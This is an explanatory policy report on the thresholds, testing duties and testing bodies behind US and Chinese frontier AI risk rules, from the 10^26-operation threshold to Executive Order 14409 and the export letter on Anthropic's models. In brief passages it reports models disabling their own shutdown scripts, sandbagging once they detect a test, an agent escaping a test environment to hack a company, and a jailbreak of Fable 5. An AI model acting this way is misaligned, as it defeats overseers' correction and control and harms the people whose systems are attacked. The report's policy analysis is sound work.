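# Thresholds, required tests and testing bodies behind the AI risks named by the United States and China

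## What does a named risk need before a government can act on it?

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest ability reached so far. Since 2023 the United States and China have both published official documents about the severe harm such models could do. The documents name much the same dangers, and three appear on both sides: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

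The plainest American wording is in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an executive order that President Joe Biden signed that October. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" covers models that make it much easier for non-experts to build or obtain CBRN weapons, that enable offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or that permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

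China's main text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity and AI security standards, has issued a new edition every September since 2024. The 2025 edition warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons", as quoted from the official English text in Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). "Loss of control" here means dangerous knowledge getting out; the framework covers AI escaping human control separately. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) said that attackers can now mount complex cyber operations by typing instructions in ordinary language. It also relayed industry reports of models that disabled their own shutdown scripts and models that deliberately performed worse once they detected a test.

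### Five parts of a usable rule

The name of a danger tells an official what to worry about. It gives no help with the particular model that a company wants to release next month. For that a government needs five further things:

1. A measure: something about the model that people can observe and put a value on, such as the computing power that went into training it or its score on a test.
2. A threshold: a stated value on that measure at which the government treats the model differently.
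3. A duty to test: a legal obligation on the developer to carry out an evaluation (a structured test of a model's abilities, behaviour or safeguards) or to submit to one.
4. A body that tests and decides: an organisation with the staff, access and authority to run the evaluation and declare which side of the threshold the model falls on.
5. A consequence: an action, fixed beforehand, that follows when a model crosses the threshold.

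A threshold with such an action attached is a trigger. Researchers often discuss a version with fewer parts, called an "if-then commitment". In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a company or regulator picks a "tripwire" capability and decides in advance what precautions that capability would require. This provides a threshold and a consequence. But a company that makes such a commitment alone also tests itself, and nobody can overrule it, so a government rule also needs the duty and the outside body.

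### A hypothetical rule on large cyberattacks

One named risk is "AI that helps carry out large cyberattacks". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, suggests as one possible red line a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. Officials could not apply this ban as it stands, because nobody has settled how to tell whether an agent is "capable". The campaign leaves such definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

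Suppose a government picks a measure. (The rule and its numbers are invented.) Testers build replicas of power-company networks and give the model to programmers with no hacking experience, who try to break in. The testers switch off the model's safeguards, because anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. An intrusion takes five steps, from getting in to reaching the machines that run the grid, and the testers record how often an attempted step succeeds. Without the model, 40% of attempted steps succeed.

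Without such a measure, a rule has to rely on phrases like "meaningful uplift", meaning a real increase in what an attacker can do. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) accept that the phrase identifies the right concern about biological weapons but find it too vague to enforce consistently. Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same results show meaningful uplift. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that even a precise rule, such as "model scores Y on benchmark", may fail to capture the policy goal of preventing harmful capabilities.

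Next comes the threshold, and here some arithmetic helps. Jackson and colleagues describe risk models that trace AI's effect on cybercrime through the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success. A crude version for the invented rule is:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × (success rate per step)⁵ × damage per successful attack

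If 50 groups each attempt two attacks a year, each attack has five steps with a 40% chance of success per step, and each successful attack causes $1 billion of damage, the expected damage is 100 × 0.4⁵ × $1 billion, or about $1 billion a year. If the model raises the success rate to 50% per step, the expected damage triples to about $3.1 billion, because the gain compounds over the five steps. A government willing to tolerate at most a doubling of the damage would set its threshold at a success rate of about 46% per step.

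This calculation is too simple because it holds the number of attackers fixed even though attacking has become easier. It also treats the steps as independent, a shortcut that Jackson and colleagues criticize in simpler risk models. The test also needs enough attempts to distinguish 40% from 46%. With 40 attempted steps, the typical sampling error is about eight percentage points, which is larger than the six-point gap. Reducing the error to two points takes about 600 attempts.

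If a government ran the test without first setting a threshold, it would get a figure, say 44%, and then have to argue about whether 44% is bad, when the developer has already paid for the training and wants to sell the model. One of the main arguments for setting limits in advance in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight.

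The duty to test might require developers to submit every model above a certain size 30 days before release. If submission is optional, the developer who expects a bad result has the most reason not to submit. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, leaves this gap. It provides for a classified threshold of cyber ability but makes submitting models voluntary.

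The testing body could be a national laboratory with security-cleared staff, its own replica networks and legal power to announce the result. Without such a body, the developer tests its own model. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Limits on test scores create the same incentive. Someone also has to decide difficult cases, such as a model that scores 45% in one round and 47% in the next.

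As a consequence, the invented rule bars the developer from releasing the model until a second test, this time with safeguards on, shows a success rate back under 46%. The developer must also guard the weights against theft in the meantime. A rule with the other four parts but no consequence would only produce an accurate report. Governments can deliberately choose a mild consequence. Biden's order required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the government, but did not require them to stop.

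Real plans can lack several parts at once. Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements by mid-November had not explained which incidents qualify (the threshold), who would staff the channel (the deciding body) or what either government should do after an alert (the consequence).

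### Kinds of threshold

The invented rule used a capability threshold, a limit on what a model can do in a test. Official documents also use thresholds based on compute, amounts of harm and graded levels, which serve different purposes.

A compute threshold is set on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second, which measures speed. The threshold is practical because a developer can forecast the total before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But the total is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do, because better data and more efficient algorithms raise ability at the same compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also notes that two things outside the original training run now matter more than they did: reinforcement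 learning, which is a further stage of training, and the computing power a model uses while it answers.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that some favour compute thresholds if governments design them well, some would avoid them as poor proxies for risk, and others would use them only alongside a closer proxy. Koessler and colleagues recommend compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve further scrutiny. That seems the most defensible use, and in the invented rule a compute threshold could define which models a developer has to submit.

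Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the danger, and Koessler and colleagues propose making them the main trigger for extra safety measures, up to a pause. Developers adopted them first. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, defines the company's own capability levels for severe risks. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues wrote that regulators had not yet used such thresholds, but Executive Order 14409 has since changed that. Even a good capability test measures only part of the risk, because harm also depends on who wants to attack and how well the targets defend themselves.

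A harm threshold is a number of deaths or an amount of money. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 state law on frontier developers, defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. To choose which capabilities deserve a tripwire, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. These figures range from $1 billion to $100 billion because they are choices about how much harm a society will tolerate. Nobody can measure the harm a model will cause before its release, so someone has to forecast it.

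Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold as an amount of harm combined with a probability. Older industries use such thresholds routinely. Under American aviation guidance, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues judged such estimates too unreliable to decide on directly. They suggested using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold, which is roughly how the arithmetic above moved from "no more than double the damage" to 46%.

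Graded risk levels sort systems into bands, such as low, medium and high. The bands can be as exact as any other threshold. British nuclear regulators call a member of the public's risk of death "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, so an engineer with a risk estimate knows which band applies. Bands can also be defined only in words, and an official then has to judge where each system belongs. TC260 introduced grading principles in 2025, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The current framework grades systems by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use.

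### Ranks of legal force

Whether a duty to test is a duty at all depends on the kind of document it sits in.

To act on a named risk, a government first needs law that can bind companies. In the United States, this includes the statutes that Congress and the state legislatures pass and the binding regulations that agencies can make under them. In China, it includes the laws that the national legislature passes, the administrative regulations that the State Council (the cabinet) issues, and the departmental rules that ministries and agencies issue.

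An executive order is an instruction from the American president to federal agencies. It can apply to companies only through powers that the president or an agency already holds, and a later president can cancel it with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's AI order in January 2025. China has no close equivalent because its executive can write rules for companies directly.

Voluntary agreements depend on their members keeping their promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including American developers and China's Zhipu AI, promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Each company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, risk estimates or something else.

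Standards are technical specifications. China marks its mandatory national standards "GB" and its recommended ones "GB/T". A recommended standard is not binding by itself, but it gains force when a regulator uses it to judge whether a company has met a binding rule. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, publishes voluntary standards and guidelines.

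Guidance documents, such as China's AI Safety Governance Framework, have the least formal force. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, said in an interview on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026) that the framework is not compulsory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. Sheehan and Singer compare it with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster. They note that TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on risk grading ten days after it released the framework's 2025 edition.

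### Institutions and documents

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models. It is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold in Executive Order 14409.

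The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main regulator of public AI services. It guided the work on the 2026 framework, as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. TC260 writes the standards, and it released the 2025 framework with CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response centre.

The main documents, in order of date:

- January 2023: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (US, guidance)
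- July 2023: Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (China, binding rule)
- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110 (US, revoked in January 2025)
- May 2024: Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul (companies from several countries, voluntary)
- 9 September 2024: TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) (China, guidance)
- April 2025: GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services (China, recommended standard)
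- 15 September 2025: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (China, guidance)
- September 2025: Senate Bill 53 (California, binding law)
- December 2025: RAISE Act (New York, binding law)
- 2 June 2026: Executive Order 14409 (US, executive order)
- 14 September 2026: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (China, guidance)

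## What did the 10^26-operation threshold require, and what is left of it?

Biden's Executive Order 14110 named three dangers and required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). That requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order. An export rule that adopted the same threshold remained in the regulations until November 2026, but nobody ever enforced it.

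### From three dangers to one number

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds a copy of the order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). To count as a "dual-use foundation model" under the order, a model had to learn from broad data, generally without human labels, and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Finally, it had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be a model that someone could easily modify to do so.

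The words "such as by" introduce the three dangers (CBRN weapons, cyberattack and evasion of human control) as examples, so other dangers could also qualify. A model counted even if its developer released it with safeguards.

Most of this is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, and parts of it are hard to apply to one that does. How much must a model help non-experts before it "substantially" lowers the barrier to a weapon? The order gave no test score for that or for the other two dangers. Instead it told the Secretary of Commerce to define technical conditions for the reporting duty and supplied temporary ones, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in section 4.2:

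- for models in general, more than 10^26 operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the letter strings that represent DNA and proteins, more than 10^23 operations;
- for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, on machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold is a speed, while the other two are total numbers of operations. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second reaches 10^26 in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum speed, and at 40% of it the same job takes 29 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered sites that could train a reportable general model in about a month.

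The cluster reporting rule was much less useful for biology. A cluster at the reporting threshold would pass 10^23 operations in 17 minutes at full speed, so a developer could train a reportable biological model on a far smaller machine that nobody had to declare. The biological threshold also fit poorly with the order's own definition, because a model trained only on protein sequences has hardly learned from "broad data". Nor did the order say what share of biological data counted as "primarily". A general model trained on every published virology paper would have faced the 10^26 threshold, a thousand times higher, because papers are text and not sequences.

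### What developers had to report

A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its flaws, and any measures it had taken to meet safety objectives.

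The order gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming. Until the guidelines came out, companies had to send the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects:

- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits for them;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
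- self-replication or propagation.

These subjects only loosely match the three named dangers. The list omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that appear in the definition. Self-replication is one way people could lose control of a model, but the definition was about models that evade oversight through deception, which the list does not mention.

The reporting duty also covered only tests that "the company has conducted", so a company that had run no biological tests had no such results to report. Once NIST's guidelines existed, companies would have to report a model's performance in relevant tests based on them, but the order still did not plainly require companies to run any.

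A bad test result had no consequence either. A developer that reported that its model had helped novices through most of the steps to produce a dangerous pathogen would have complied with the order. Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to delay the release, order a second test or demand changes to the model. In the terms of the previous section, the order had a measure and a threshold, but crossing the threshold triggered only a duty to report, not a duty to test.

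This is partly because Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to study the industries that national defence depends on. BIS, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, therefore had to present the reports as an industrial survey. In its draft rule, it argued that the government needed to know which models were reliable enough for military equipment and which an adversary could misuse.

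Biden's order also took steps toward stronger requirements. It told the Energy Department to build tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. It told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways to oversee models that pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, including requirements for safety evaluations. But it did not require companies to give either department their models.

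Some reporting did happen through a mandatory survey, which BIS sent to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. That September, BIS proposed in the Federal Register (2024) to make the survey quarterly. A company planning a training run above 10^26 operations in the next six months would notify BIS by email, and would then have 30 days to answer the questions BIS sent. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated that this would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year.

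The proposal kept the 10^26-operation threshold and moved the biological models to a separate survey. In the threshold for computing clusters, it raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Dropping that condition would have mattered more for any developer that spread one training run over several sites.

### How much training is 10^26 operations?

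For the neural networks behind language models, a standard estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of one. When the model processes a token, it does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. BIS's draft also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. Without that convention, a developer could have counted the pair as one and halved its total.

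| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.0 × 10^26 | just above |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 times below |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China, 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times below |

DeepSeek-V3 is so far below the threshold because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, and the rest add no operations. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, eighteen times too many. To cross the threshold with 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 450 trillion training tokens, thirty times what it used.

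The leading American developers do not publish parameter and token counts for their current models, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for those models. They can only work out which counts would exceed the threshold. For example, a model that used 200 billion parameters per token would exceed it at about 83 trillion training tokens.

The formula also leaves out later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. BIS meant to count these stages, and its draft defined training as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power". But the threshold applied to a "training run", and the draft did not specify whether to add successive runs together. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations for initial training and the same number for reinforcement learning would have used 1.2 × 10^26 in total, but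 no single run would have exceeded the threshold.

### Is compute a good stand-in for danger?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that developers can forecast how much compute a training run will use, so the government can learn about the run while there is still time to prepare.

The total is also hard to dispute because it can be calculated in two ways, from the formula above or from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them running at 40% of their maximum for 29 days perform 10^26 operations. If a company's two figures differ widely, an official has reason to ask why. People can still disagree about how to count operations, as BIS's note on multiplications and additions shows, but one sentence in a rule can settle that, which it could not do for "meaningful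 uplift".

Small companies also fell below the threshold. BIS estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It added that 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use".

That count is now more than two years old. BIS expected the number to grow, but the reports that would have produced a newer official count have stopped. The 2024 figure still helps in reading the table, because it shows that nearly every other model at the time was also below the threshold, not just DeepSeek-V3, which was at one-thirtieth of it. Biden's officials had set the threshold to catch the next generation of models.

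*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the use of computing thresholds. A common objection is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would then take 1.25 × 10^25 in October 2026, one-eighth of the threshold.

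The order addressed this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly, but the updates might have moved the threshold in the wrong direction. BIS remarked that updates could limit how many more companies the rule covered as the industry grew, which would mean raising the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Lowering it enough to keep covering the same abilities would add companies every year, while keeping the list of companies short would leave dangerous abilities uncovered. The order did not specify which aim should take priority.

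Distillation raises a different problem, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers and give it some of the large model's ability without repeating the large model's training. A small model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, needs 1.8 × 10^24 operations, about 55 times below the threshold. If the large model was above the threshold and its developer had to report, the government would already know about the ability, but BIS's proposal covered only American persons and companies and people located in the United States. Even then, the government would have learned about the first company's safeguards and security, including how it protected its weights, but not about the second company's.

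The threshold also does not count the compute a model uses while it answers. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 uses about 7 × 10^10 operations per token. If a user lets it reason for 100,000 tokens on each of a thousand attempts at a problem, it uses about 7 × 10^18 operations. That is a tiny fraction of 10^26, but it can determine whether the model finds a software flaw. This seems the hardest objection to meet. A regulator can lower a training threshold to keep pace with better algorithms, but no training threshold can distinguish between brief and extended use of the same model. The threshold for computing clusters would have helped a little by showing the government where the largest machines were.

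How much this matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If developers only have to file a report, a false alarm wastes some staff time, and a missed model leaves the government no worse informed than it was. Compute is a good enough measure for that purpose, and Koessler and colleagues' advice to use it as a first filter fits the order well. If crossing the threshold triggers an export ban or a halt in training, a false alarm could cost a company billions of dollars, and developers would have a strong reason to design models that fall just under the threshold.

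### Revocation and the export rule

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (note to the US Code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). BIS had not finished its reporting rule, so the quarterly reports never began. In another order, published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order.

By then BIS had already reused the 10^26 threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced models. A new entry on the export control list, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters would need a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for companies based in a list of favoured countries if they stored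 the weights securely.

BIS tried to close gaps in the control. According to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the control also covered weights produced abroad in facilities that were themselves subject to American export rules, such as data centres full of controlled chips. Fine-tuning or compressing a foreign-produced model did not free it from control. BIS also warned cloud companies that they could become accomplices if they rented out computing power for such a model and the customer then exported the weights without a licence.

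A company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model would now need permission to export the weights, whereas Biden's order had required only a report. The company could still train a model of any size and sell access to it at home. The threshold still measured only how much computing the training had used.

The rule required exporters to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It described the rescission as "announced" in one version of its press release and "initiated" in the other. The difference mattered legally because an agency normally has to issue a new regulation to remove an existing one, and Commerce had not done so.

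Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the press release was a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to send it to Congress before it could take effect, and Congress could then vote to strike it down. Commerce argued that it had only described how it would use its discretion while it prepared a replacement.

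In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, GAO agreed that the planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule was not final, since Commerce had not taken the necessary steps. But the order to stop enforcing the rule was final. It applied to every exporter going forward and suspended the rule's licensing and reporting requirements in practice. GAO concluded that the order was itself a rule and that Commerce had to submit it to Congress. The AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

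The regulator had told exporters to ignore a rule that was still law. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control statute and a promise not to enforce the rule may not last that long. A company that sent model weights abroad could therefore still face liability under the 10^26-operation threshold.

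The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the confusion by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS noted that nobody had ever enforced the AI Diffusion Rule. The rescission removed entry 4E091, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, but BIS kept some of the provisions on chips.

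The federal reporting duty and the federal control on weights no longer exist. State laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 still use 10^26 to decide which developers they cover. China's risk grading also includes a computing threshold, but the number is still blank. A future American president could restore the reporting duty without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act's information powers in force.

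### The new line for data centres

The November rule also sets a compute threshold, but for a different purpose. Before the rule, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in a third country. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Biden's order had tried to address the same gap by telling Commerce to propose requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

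Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between buildings.

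At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 units equal 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 750 H100 chips. That is about 1/130 of the cluster threshold in Biden's order. Machines at the new limit would need more than four years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, but they could match DeepSeek-V3's training total in about 50 days, or in just over four months at 40% of full speed. Unlike the old threshold, the new limit is low enough to affect Chinese developers who work at DeepSeek's scale.

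BIS justified the rule by citing dangers much like those in Biden's order, including more effective weapons of mass destruction and cyber-espionage. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on where the customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it gets. The rule would apply equally to a customer training a harmless translation model above the limit and one training a model to break into power grids.

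## How does the US government now decide which models to review?

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 puts the director of the NSA in charge of the decision. The NSA compares a model's hacking ability with a secret threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". This measures the danger more directly than Biden's count of training operations. But the threshold covers only one of the three named dangers, and developers can decline to take part. The threshold was also not due until 1 August, and by then the administration had held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models by other means.

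### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA, the agency that defends civilian federal networks). They had to consult the Commerce Department, where CAISI was already testing frontier models under agreements with developers.

Their first task was to build a "classified benchmarking process", a secret set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". The White House text does not define those capabilities. Outsiders cannot tell whether the tests, for example, resemble the invented power-grid exercise described earlier or count the unknown flaws that a model finds in a web browser.

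The second task was to set the threshold. The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The phrase could mean choosing the threshold or judging whether a particular model reaches it. Mingyan Liu interprets it as both in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The order doesn't require the director to wait for a developer to ask, as Tillipman notes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026), so the NSA could designate a model that nobody submitted.

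The third task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer can also help officials choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

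A draft from May had set the review period at 90 days. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that his former AI adviser David Sacks had telephoned him that morning, worried that voluntary review could become licensing. Developers had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, the government would have six models under review at any one time with 90-day reviews, compared with two with 30-day reviews.

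The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, and everyone else may have to wait longer. A developer that planned to supply its partners on 1 October could give the government access from 1 September. The order sets no date for public release and does not define "trusted partner". Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* raises the possibility that a developer and the government could restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely.

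Section 3(c) adds that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Section 5 states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to challenge a designation.

The order therefore provides three of the five parts of a usable rule: a deciding body, a secret measure and a secret threshold. It does not require testing or set a consequence for crossing the threshold. The order itself does not stop a developer from releasing a model to the public the same day it crosses the threshold.

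### A threshold for one danger

The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the order sets no threshold for help with biological weapons or for loss of control. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but could not break into a computer would fall below the threshold wherever the NSA set it. The strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both biology and hacking, so the cyber test will probably catch some models that also pose biological risks. It will miss specialised biological models, such as those trained on DNA and protein sequences, which had their own threshold in Biden's order.

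Loss of control also overlaps with hacking. Shortly before the framework was finished, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Rozen (2026) recounts in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. A hacking benchmark can show that a model is capable of such a break-in, but a threshold for loss of control would also have to account for how likely the model is to attempt one when nobody wants it to.

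### Export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic had just released Mythos 5, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and Fable 5, a general-purpose version with safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, even its own foreign employees in the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

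Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in the world.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

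Both grounds required Commerce to go beyond its earlier practice. The AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights, but this letter treated the model itself as controlled technology. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Commerce did not identify that item in the letter. Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, had suggested that using cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

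Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. In this case, a user asked Fable 5 to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's staff reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and they reported that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

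Mayer Brown, citing public reports, gives a more alarming account, in which a bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. The administration also told reporters that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was a poor reason to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities, and the company believed that no developer could make a model completely resistant to narrow ones. If one narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, every developer would have to stop releasing frontier models. This is a good argument against such a rule, but it is less persuasive if the government's standard also depended on what the model could do without its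 safeguards, because a jailbreak of a stronger model can expose more. Without a published standard, it is unclear which of the two Commerce meant.

The legal phrase "unacceptable risk" has no numerical threshold, and the order's own threshold was not due for another seven weeks. That threshold would not have answered the question anyway, because it measures what a model can do, and the dispute over Fable 5 was about how well the safeguards held. A very capable model could be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards worked.

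In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told members of the House that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When they asked whether BIS had done the analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI. Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review, which he said the law did not require. For an ordinary export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application too.

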